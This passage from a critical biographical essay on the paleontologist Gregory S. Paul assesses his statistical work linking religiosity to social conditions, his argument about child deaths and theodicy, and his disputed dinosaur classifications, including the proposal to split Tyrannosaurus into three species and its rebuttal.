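Paul next explained why some rich countries stay religious, in *Why the Gods Are Not Winning* (2007), an essay for Edge written with the sociologist Phil Zuckerman. The essay responds to two Foreign Policy articles that had announced a worldwide revival of faith. One attributed the revival to democracy and the other to believers' high birth rates.

Paul and Zuckerman took their figures from the *World Christian Encyclopedia*, whose evangelical compilers had no reason to exaggerate the number of nonbelievers. Between 1900 and 2000, the number of nonreligious people rose from 3.2 million to 918 million. Christians stayed at about a third of the world's population and Hindus at about a seventh. Muslims grew from an eighth to a fifth, but almost entirely through births. Paul and Zuckerman concluded that only disbelief was winning large numbers of converts.

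They were too quick to call this growth voluntary. Many of the world's nonreligious people live in China, where a communist government spent decades suppressing religion. Paul left communist countries out of his 2009 study because of such suppression. Births also affect each group's share of the population. The encyclopedia's compilers expected Islam to reach a quarter of the world's population by 2050, but the Pew Research Center estimated in 2025 that it had already reached that share in 2020.

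Their forecast for the United States was more accurate. In the 1970s, Americans who took the Bible literally outnumbered those who thought it a book of fables and legends by about three to one. Paul and Zuckerman expected the skeptics to overtake the literalists in a couple of decades, and in Gallup's polls this happened in ten years.

They argued that people turn to the supernatural when they are afraid. A middle-class American who lost a job could then lose health insurance and the house, and so had more reason to want a protector than a Swede, who would still have a doctor and an income. They dismissed the popular theory that competition among churches keeps Americans religious, because Australia and New Zealand also separate church and state but are much less devout. Paul credits the general argument about security to Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, who made it in *Sacred and Secular*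 (2004).

### The 2009 paper and its test of the idea

Paul quantified this argument in a 2009 paper in the journal Evolutionary Psychology. He collected 25 indicators of social and economic conditions, with additions to the earlier list including prison numbers, divorce, alcohol, corruption, poverty and working hours. On each indicator, the worst country scored 0, the best scored 10, and the rest fell in between. He averaged these to give each country a score on what he called the Successful Societies Scale. He built a second scale from seven measures of religious belief and practice, with 10 as the most secular.

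Norway scored highest for social success, at 8.0, and the United States scored lowest, at 2.9, doing worst on 14 of the 25 indicators. The correlation between the two scales is 0.71, or 0.53 without the United States.

The scale has a flaw that favors Paul's conclusion. Four of the 25 indicators are rates of gonorrhea and syphilis, for which he had figures from only six or seven countries. American rates were so high that every other country with figures scored close to 10 on these indicators, and most of those countries were quite secular. Ireland, Italy and Spain had no figures, so these indicators could not raise their scores. Without the four indicators, the gap between Norway and the United States narrows but remains, with Norway scoring about 7.6 and the United States about 3.4.

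Paul answered several of the 2006 objections. He published the correlations and the data, ran every comparison with and without the United States, and said what he meant by a religious country. At Jensen's suggestion, he added alcohol and suicide at all ages. He did not think marriage and birth rates were good measures of social health, but he included them because religious writers cared about them and the United States would do well on them.

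He did not add more countries, arguing that poorer ones keep unreliable statistics and differ in too many other ways. That is defensible, but it means his explanation of the origin of religion everywhere rests on 17 rich democracies. More seriously, he still did not control for other factors. He checked immigration and cultural diversity one at a time, found weak correlations, and set them aside. Inequality predicts success on his scale better than religiosity does, at −0.82, partly because it is one of the 25 measures that make up the scale.

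Paul thinks the causes run both ways. Insecurity makes people religious, and conservative believers then vote against the welfare programs that would make them secure. He considers the first effect the stronger, since no secular democracy has had a major religious revival. He also argues that religion is a "superficial" way of coping with stress and not a deep part of human nature, as language is, because hundreds of millions of people gave it up within a few decades without apparent harm. This is a good argument against the idea that everyone needs religion, but a weaker one against the idea that people have an inborn tendency towards it which only shows in hard times, a possibility Paul allows for.

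Later research supports part of this. The economist Jeanet Sinding Bentzen found in *Acts of God?* (2019) that people become more religious after an earthquake strikes their district. Because people's beliefs do not affect where earthquakes strike, this is better evidence that danger can make people religious than any comparison of countries.

Paul also had to explain why religious Americans tend to be happier and healthier than other Americans if religion goes with social failure. He suggested that churches work like clubs, offering members help that the government does not, so Americans outside them go without it. Consistent with this, *Whose Moral Community?*, a study of American counties, found that nonreligious people in devout counties were markedly more likely than religious people there to report poor health, while in less religious counties there was little difference between the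 two groups.

The recent history of the United States fits this explanation less well. In *Giving Up on God* (2020), Inglehart reported that 43 of 49 countries had become less religious since about 2007, and that the shift was largest among Americans. Insecurity may well help to keep a country religious, but Americans evidently did not have to become secure first, since they 
became less religious without gaining a Scandinavian welfare state or becoming noticeably more equal. Inglehart attributed much of the change to the decline of traditional rules about sex and childbearing.

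### The child death argument

Besides his statistics on living believers, Paul made an argument about whether their God could be good. A theodicy is an attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. In *Theodicy's Problem*, dated 2007 in the journal Philosophy and Theology, Paul complained that both sides of this debate had concentrated on adults and human wickedness, and that nobody had counted the children.

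His count starts from a demographer's estimate that about 100 billion people have been born. Before 1800 at least half of all children died before growing up, so at least 50 billion children have died. Disease killed most of them, and murder and war killed a tiny share. Paul guesses that malaria alone may have killed 20 billion. He also assumes that three quarters of pregnancies end naturally before birth, which adds about 300 billion deaths.

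The figure of 50 billion is rough but reasonable, because records from many preindustrial societies show that about half of children died. The numbers for malaria and for pregnancies are much less reliable, but the argument does not depend on them.

Paul first uses it against the claim that this is the best of all possible worlds. The theologian John Hick held that God made the world hard so that people could grow into better souls. Paul replies that hundreds of millions of people in rich countries now lead safe lives, and that few Christians think this makes them unfit for heaven. He argues that if safety does not harm souls now, most of the earlier suffering was unnecessary, and that God could have prevented much of it by putting some advice about clean water and mosquitoes in the Bible.

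He then turns to the free will argument that God allows suffering so that people can freely choose him. Someone has to grow up to make that choice, and about half of those born never did. Paul asks what happens to them after death. It would be unjust for God to destroy them or send them to hell, and unfair to keep them out of heaven in limbo. If they go straight to heaven, then heaven is full of souls who never chose to be there, and a hard life on earth was not needed to get in. A child would then be better off dying young than growing up and risking damnation.

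This is a strong argument against the view that *every* person must freely choose God in this life. Paul himself says that one exception would already be a problem for that view. But for most of history, dying young was as common as growing up, so early death cannot be treated as a rare exception to God's plan.

He overreaches in calling the defenses "falsified". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* distinguishes arguments that God and evil are incompatible from arguments that evil is evidence against God. A defense against the first kind only has to describe a possible reason for the suffering. A death toll cannot show that no such reason exists, though it can still make a good God much less likely.

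Theists have several replies. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen extends the free will defense to natural disasters by suggesting that early humans turned away from God and lost his protection, and that their descendants live with the results. This accounts for malaria, but it means that God lets infants die for what their ancestors did. Franklin (2020) argues that theodicies based on free will and on the growth of souls have the moral faults that critics find in them.

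A better reply is that children who die can grow up and choose in the next life. Hick thought that souls go on developing after death, but Paul does not include this among the possible fates of a dead child. This reply preserves free will and keeps automata out of heaven. But if a soul can mature without a life on earth, Hick still has to explain why anyone needs a hard life here. God did not have to provide one, since orthodox theists hold that he was free to create nothing at all, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*.

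Other theists answer that God may have reasons that humans cannot see. Paul's figures cannot refute this, though a believer who gives this answer is no longer offering a theodicy. Paul has since repeated the argument in *How the Megadisasters of the Innocents Disprove the Existence of a Benign and Moral Creator*. There he grants that science cannot firmly disprove a creator, and claims only that the deaths rule out a kind one.

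## Later dinosaur books and disputed species, 2001 to 2026

Paul kept publishing on dinosaurs while he wrote about religion. In *Dinosaurs of the Air* (2002, though some lists give 2001), he returned to an idea from *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World*, that some birdlike theropods had flying ancestors. Biologists call the loss of flight in such a lineage secondary flightlessness. Ostriches and penguins are living examples.

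### Dinosaurs of the Air

*Archaeopteryx* had wings, but the dromaeosaurs, most of which lived much later and could not fly, had skeletons that were in some ways more like a modern bird's. They had large bony breastplates, where birds anchor their flight muscles, and bony struts that braced the ribs against one another. No *Archaeopteryx* fossil clearly shows either feature. Dromaeosaur wrists folded like a bird's, and long bony rods stiffened their tails, as in some pterosaurs (flying reptiles). Paul concluded that dromaeosaurs had inherited these features from ancestors that flew better than *Archaeopteryx*, much as kiwis inherited their stubby wings from birds that flew. He made the same argument about the oviraptorosaurs, a group of mostly toothless, beaked theropods.

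The rival view is that these features first evolved in animals that had never flown. A folding wrist keeps a long feathered hand out of the way, a breastplate can anchor arms that seize prey, and rib struts help birds breathe. Flying animals would then have used these features for a new purpose. Most family trees support this view because they place *Archaeopteryx* on the bird side of the split between birds and dromaeosaurs. Paul's idea can then be right only if flight evolved before that split.

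Later evidence is mixed. *Microraptor*, a small Chinese dromaeosaur with long flight feathers on all four limbs, could at least glide. Rui Pei and colleagues (2020) estimated which of these animals had wings large enough for their weight to fly under their own power, and concluded that the ability had probably evolved at least three times, which counts against a single flying ancestor. Yosef Kiat and Jingmai O'Connor (2024) found that flying birds nearly always have nine to eleven long feathers on each hand, while flightless birds vary far more. *Caudipteryx*, an early oviraptorosaur with wings much too small for flight, had nine, so they thought its ancestors might have flown. Paul's idea therefore remains open, though nobody has found a flying ancestor of *Velociraptor*.

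### The field guides

Princeton University Press published *The Princeton Field Guide to Dinosaurs* in 2010. It has short entries on more than 700 species, about 400 skeletal restorations, many paintings, and a 65-page introduction to dinosaur biology and the world the animals lived in. The 2016 edition added about 100 species, and a third edition followed in 2024. Paul also wrote companion guides to pterosaurs and to sea reptiles (both 2022), to predatory dinosaurs (2024), and to sauropods and their early relatives (2026).

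In his Scientific American review of the first edition, Naish called it the ultimate Greg Paul book. He was delighted by the skeletons, some of which showed animals that nobody had reconstructed before. He thought much less of the text, where Paul kept describing species as "standard" for their group instead of listing the features that identify them. Paul also scattered related animals over several pages, which made them hard to compare.

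Naish's main complaint was about names. Paul put five genera of horned dinosaurs into *Centrosaurus*, and moved the Argentine predator *Giganotosaurus* into the African genus *Carcharodontosaurus*. He had merged *Deinonychus* with *Velociraptor* on similar grounds in 1988 and explained why, but in the guide he mostly gave no reasons. He classified *Sapeornis*, a long-winged animal that most researchers regard as an early bird, as an oviraptorosaur. That would suit his ideas about flightlessness well, but Naish pointed out that no anatomical analysis supported it. Paul also made the early tyrannosaur relative *Guanlong* a species of another genus, an idea from a 2006 conference talk by Thomas Carr, later Paul's chief opponent over *Tyrannosaurus*.

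Naish advised readers to ignore the book's classification, and the Italian paleontologist Andrea Cau did the same in the title of a blog post. Stephen Brusatte, another paleontologist, admired the art but thought a book without references was no use as scientific literature. This is a little harsh, since field guides don't usually have references, but Paul's book also renamed some of the animals, which field guides don't usually do.

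### The dispute over copying

The guide appeared shortly before Paul's 2011 quarrel with other artists over his skeletal drawings and their poses. The scientific illustrator Kalliopi Monoyios explained his position sympathetically in Scientific American's *Art in the service of science*. Paleontologists and artists had widely adopted his drawing style, and he lost commissions as a result. Monoyios could give up the rights to her work because the University of Chicago paid her a salary, but such posts were disappearing. The Field Museum in Chicago had cut three of its four illustrators the year before.

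The case against Paul is that paleontologists need conventions, because they compare animals by putting drawings side by side, which is harder if every artist has to choose a different pose. Monoyios accepted this, but thought the imitation was illegal in strict copyright terms. That seems too strong, because copyright protects a particular drawing and generally not a method or a style. Paul had a good claim against anyone who traced his work, but a poor one against someone who measured the bones and drew the animal running. Some artists gave way anyway, including Scott Hartman, a leading maker of skeletal drawings, who promised to redraw about 100 of his own.

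### The names he coined

Paul's most successful dinosaur name is *Giraffatitan*, for the giant East African sauropod that museums had long labeled *Brachiosaurus*. In 1988 he proposed it only as a subgenus, a division within *Brachiosaurus*. The name succeeded because other researchers raised it to a full genus, and in 2009 Michael Taylor listed 26 differences between the two animals.

Paul was right that earlier workers had put too many iguanodonts, a group of large plant-eaters, into *Iguanodon*, but he split them into too many genera. His names *Mantellisaurus* (2007), for a lightly built English species, and *Dakotadon* (2008), for one from South Dakota, are both in general use. Andrew McDonald (2012) judged that *Dollodon*, which Paul had named in 2008, was the same as *Mantellisaurus*. In 2012 Paul named *Darwinsaurus*, *Huxleysaurus* and *Mantellodon*. Within a year David Norman had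 rejected all three, assigning the first two to *Hypselospinus*, an existing genus, and the third to *Mantellisaurus*.

In October 2025 Paul named *Utetitan zellaguymondeweyae*, a titanosaur, one of the last major group of sauropods. Paleontologists had usually put the giant sauropods that lived in the American Southwest at the end of the Cretaceous into one genus, *Alamosaurus*. Paul argued from their bones and the ages of the rocks that there was more than one kind. Other specialists have had little time to examine his argument.

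### Three species of Tyrannosaurus

*Tyrannosaurus rex* lived in western North America for more than a million years, until the extinction 66 million years ago. In March 2022 Paul, Scott Persons and Jay Van Raalte proposed that its fossils belong to three species. The idea of dividing the fossils was not new, and Witton (2022) points out that the features Paul and his colleagues used were familiar from older work, including a 2008 study by Peter Larson.

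The team collected measurements from 37 skeletons, as Greshko (2022), in *Should T. rex be 3 species?*, reports. They had usable thigh bones from 24 of them, and could assign 28 to the lower, middle or upper part of the rocks. They divided the length of each thigh bone by its circumference, so that a low number means a sturdy bone. They also checked whether an animal had one or two slender, chisel-like teeth at the front of each side of the lower jaw. Paul, Persons and Van Raalte (2022), in *Tyrannosaurus imperator*, *Tyrannosaurus regina* and *Tyrannosaurus rex*, the formal entries for the three species, set out these definitions:

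| | *T. imperator* | *T. rex* | *T. regina* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh bone, length divided by circumference | 2.4 or less | about 2.4 or less | over 2.4 |
| Slender front teeth on each side | usually two | usually one | usually one |
| Rock layers | lower, possibly middle | upper, possibly middle | upper, possibly middle |
| Defining skeleton | "Sue", Field Museum, Chicago | Carnegie Museum, Pittsburgh | Smithsonian, Washington |

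By this measure, a thigh bone 1.3 meters long counts as sturdy if it is at least 54 centimeters around.

Paul and his colleagues argued that these skeletons varied more than those of other large predators, including *Allosaurus* and several other tyrannosaurs. They thought sex could not explain the pattern, because if one sex were sturdy and the other slender, both builds should occur at every level of the rocks, but the oldest animals were all sturdy. The slender animals are not simply young ones either, since the thigh bone of "Stan", which they assigned to *T. regina*, is slightly longer than Sue's. They proposed that an early, sturdy species gave rise to two later ones. *Triceratops* provides a good precedent, since one species replaces another from the lower to the upper layers of the same rocks.

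The three species are weakly defined, though. *T. imperator* and *T. rex* have the same sort of thigh bone, so they differ only in one small tooth, which is only "usually" present, and in the depth of the rock where their fossils are found. Persons himself told Greshko that he would not be surprised if the three definitions proved wrong, though he was confident there had been more than one species.

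According to Smithsonian Magazine, Paul told people who disliked the idea to publish a refutation. Seven paleontologists did so within months. In *Insufficient Evidence for Multiple Species of Tyrannosaurus in the Latest Cretaceous* (2022), Carr, Napoli and colleagues ran a cluster analysis on the published thigh bone and tooth ratios. This method starts with each specimen in its own group and repeatedly joins the most similar ones to show how many distinct groups the data support. Each set of ratios formed a single group. The critics explain in the University of Maryland's *Study Refutes Claim that Tyrannosaurus Rex Was Three Separate Species* (2022) that Paul's team had fixed the number of groups before running their own test, so that test could not show whether the groups existed.

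Carr and colleagues then compared the thigh bones with those of 112 species of living birds and four extinct theropods, and found nothing unusual about the variation in *Tyrannosaurus*. They also remeasured the front teeth of the same specimens and got different results. They could not assign several excellent skulls to any of the three species. Finally, they objected that dividing the rocks into thirds was too crude, because nobody had shown that the lower third in one place was the same age as the lower third in another. They concluded that all the animals were *T. rex*.

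The rebuttal seriously weakened the case Paul's team had made, because both of its main supports, unusual variation and distinct clusters, had failed. The tooth evidence matters most, since without it the sturdy animals differ only in age. But the rebuttal does not prove there was only one species. Two closely related species can easily overlap in a couple of measurements, and David Hone, one of the critics, still thought there was a good chance of more than one.

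Paul replied in 2025 with a long article and an even longer supplement. In *A presentation of the current data on the exceptionally diverse nontyrannosaurid eutyrannosaur*, he rejects the assumption that a genus contains one species until someone proves otherwise. He argues that a genus is more likely to have split into several species the longer it lasts. He adds that paleontologists often separate species by one or two small features that overlap, and that even lions and tigers are hard to tell apart from their bones. He also complains that other researchers have named species of *Allosaurus* on similar evidence with little protest. He has a point about the attention, because Carr had told the New York Times that the proposal needed an answer partly because the public cares about *T. rex*. Still, Paul's general argument makes it likely that there were several species but doesn't show which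 skeleton belongs to which species.

This required new anatomical evidence, and he offered some, including the shape of the bony bump behind and above the eye. He describes it as a long, low spindle in *T. imperator* and a tall disc in *T. rex*. In his table, however, only two skulls have the disc, and he gives no score for the skeleton that defines *T. rex*.

His measurements of the upper jaw are better evidence. He compared the width of one opening in the bone with the narrowest part of the pillar beside it. In all six skulls that he assigns to *T. regina*, the opening is at least 3.76 times as wide as the pillar, while in the other eleven it is at most 3.33 times. The thigh bones show no such gap. But the other three of his four new skull measurements overlap, so this gap could be chance in such a small sample. To confirm it, someone would need to find the same gap in skulls that Paul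 did not use. He also set out a fallback scheme in which *T. regina* is part of *T. rex* and only *T. imperator* is separate.

Other researchers have given him limited support. Nicholas Longrich and Evan Saitta (2024) were provisionally open to several species and tentatively assigned some fossils to *T. imperator*. Sebastian Dalman and colleagues (2024) named an older species from New Mexico, *Tyrannosaurus mcraeensis*, from a specimen that Paul's team had listed, with a question mark, under *T. imperator*. The new species would give *Tyrannosaurus* more than one species, but it does not directly affect how the later animals are classified.

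### Nanotyrannus

Paul's views on the much smaller tyrannosaurs from the same rocks have fared better. In 1988 Robert Bakker and colleagues named one small skull *Nanotyrannus*, and Paul named two other small tyrannosaurs in his book that year. Many paleontologists later decided that all such fossils were young *T. rex*. Paul provisionally agreed in his 2010 guide, but Longrich and Saitta argued in 2024 that *Nanotyrannus* was real, and in June 2025 Paul agreed with them. His simplest argument was that some of the small animals had hands as large as an adult *Tyrannosaurus*'s or larger, and hands do not shrink as an animal grows. These animals also had more teeth than the adults.

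Four months later, in *Nanotyrannus and Tyrannosaurus coexisted at the close of the Cretaceous*, Zanno and Napoli (2025) described the nearly complete skeleton of a small, almost fully grown animal. They concluded that *Nanotyrannus* was a separate genus outside the tyrannosaur family proper, with two species, *N. lancensis* and *N. lethaeus*. Scientific American reported that Carr was more cautious, arguing that an adult skeleton does not by itself define a species and that researchers need more small *T. rex* fossils for comparison.

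Lindsay Zanno and James Napoli had helped write the 2022 rebuttal of Paul. Their finding that *Nanotyrannus* was not a young *T. rex* supports his view that several kinds of tyrannosaur lived together at the end of the Cretaceous, but not his division of *T. rex* into separate species. It also removes a possible source of error, because researchers who mistake *Nanotyrannus* for young *T. rex* will misjudge how *T. rex* changed as it grew.

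Paul has since divided the small tyrannosaurs much further than Zanno and Napoli did, giving separate genera to two that they kept in one. Paul (2026), in *The taxonomics of the lithe basal eutyrannosaur genera and species*, moves *lethaeus* to a new genus, *Gilmoretyrannus*, names another small tyrannosaur *Larsonvenator elegans*, and counts seven species in five genera. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier views on genera, since in 2010 he put five kinds of horned dinosaur, with very different horns and frills, into one genus.
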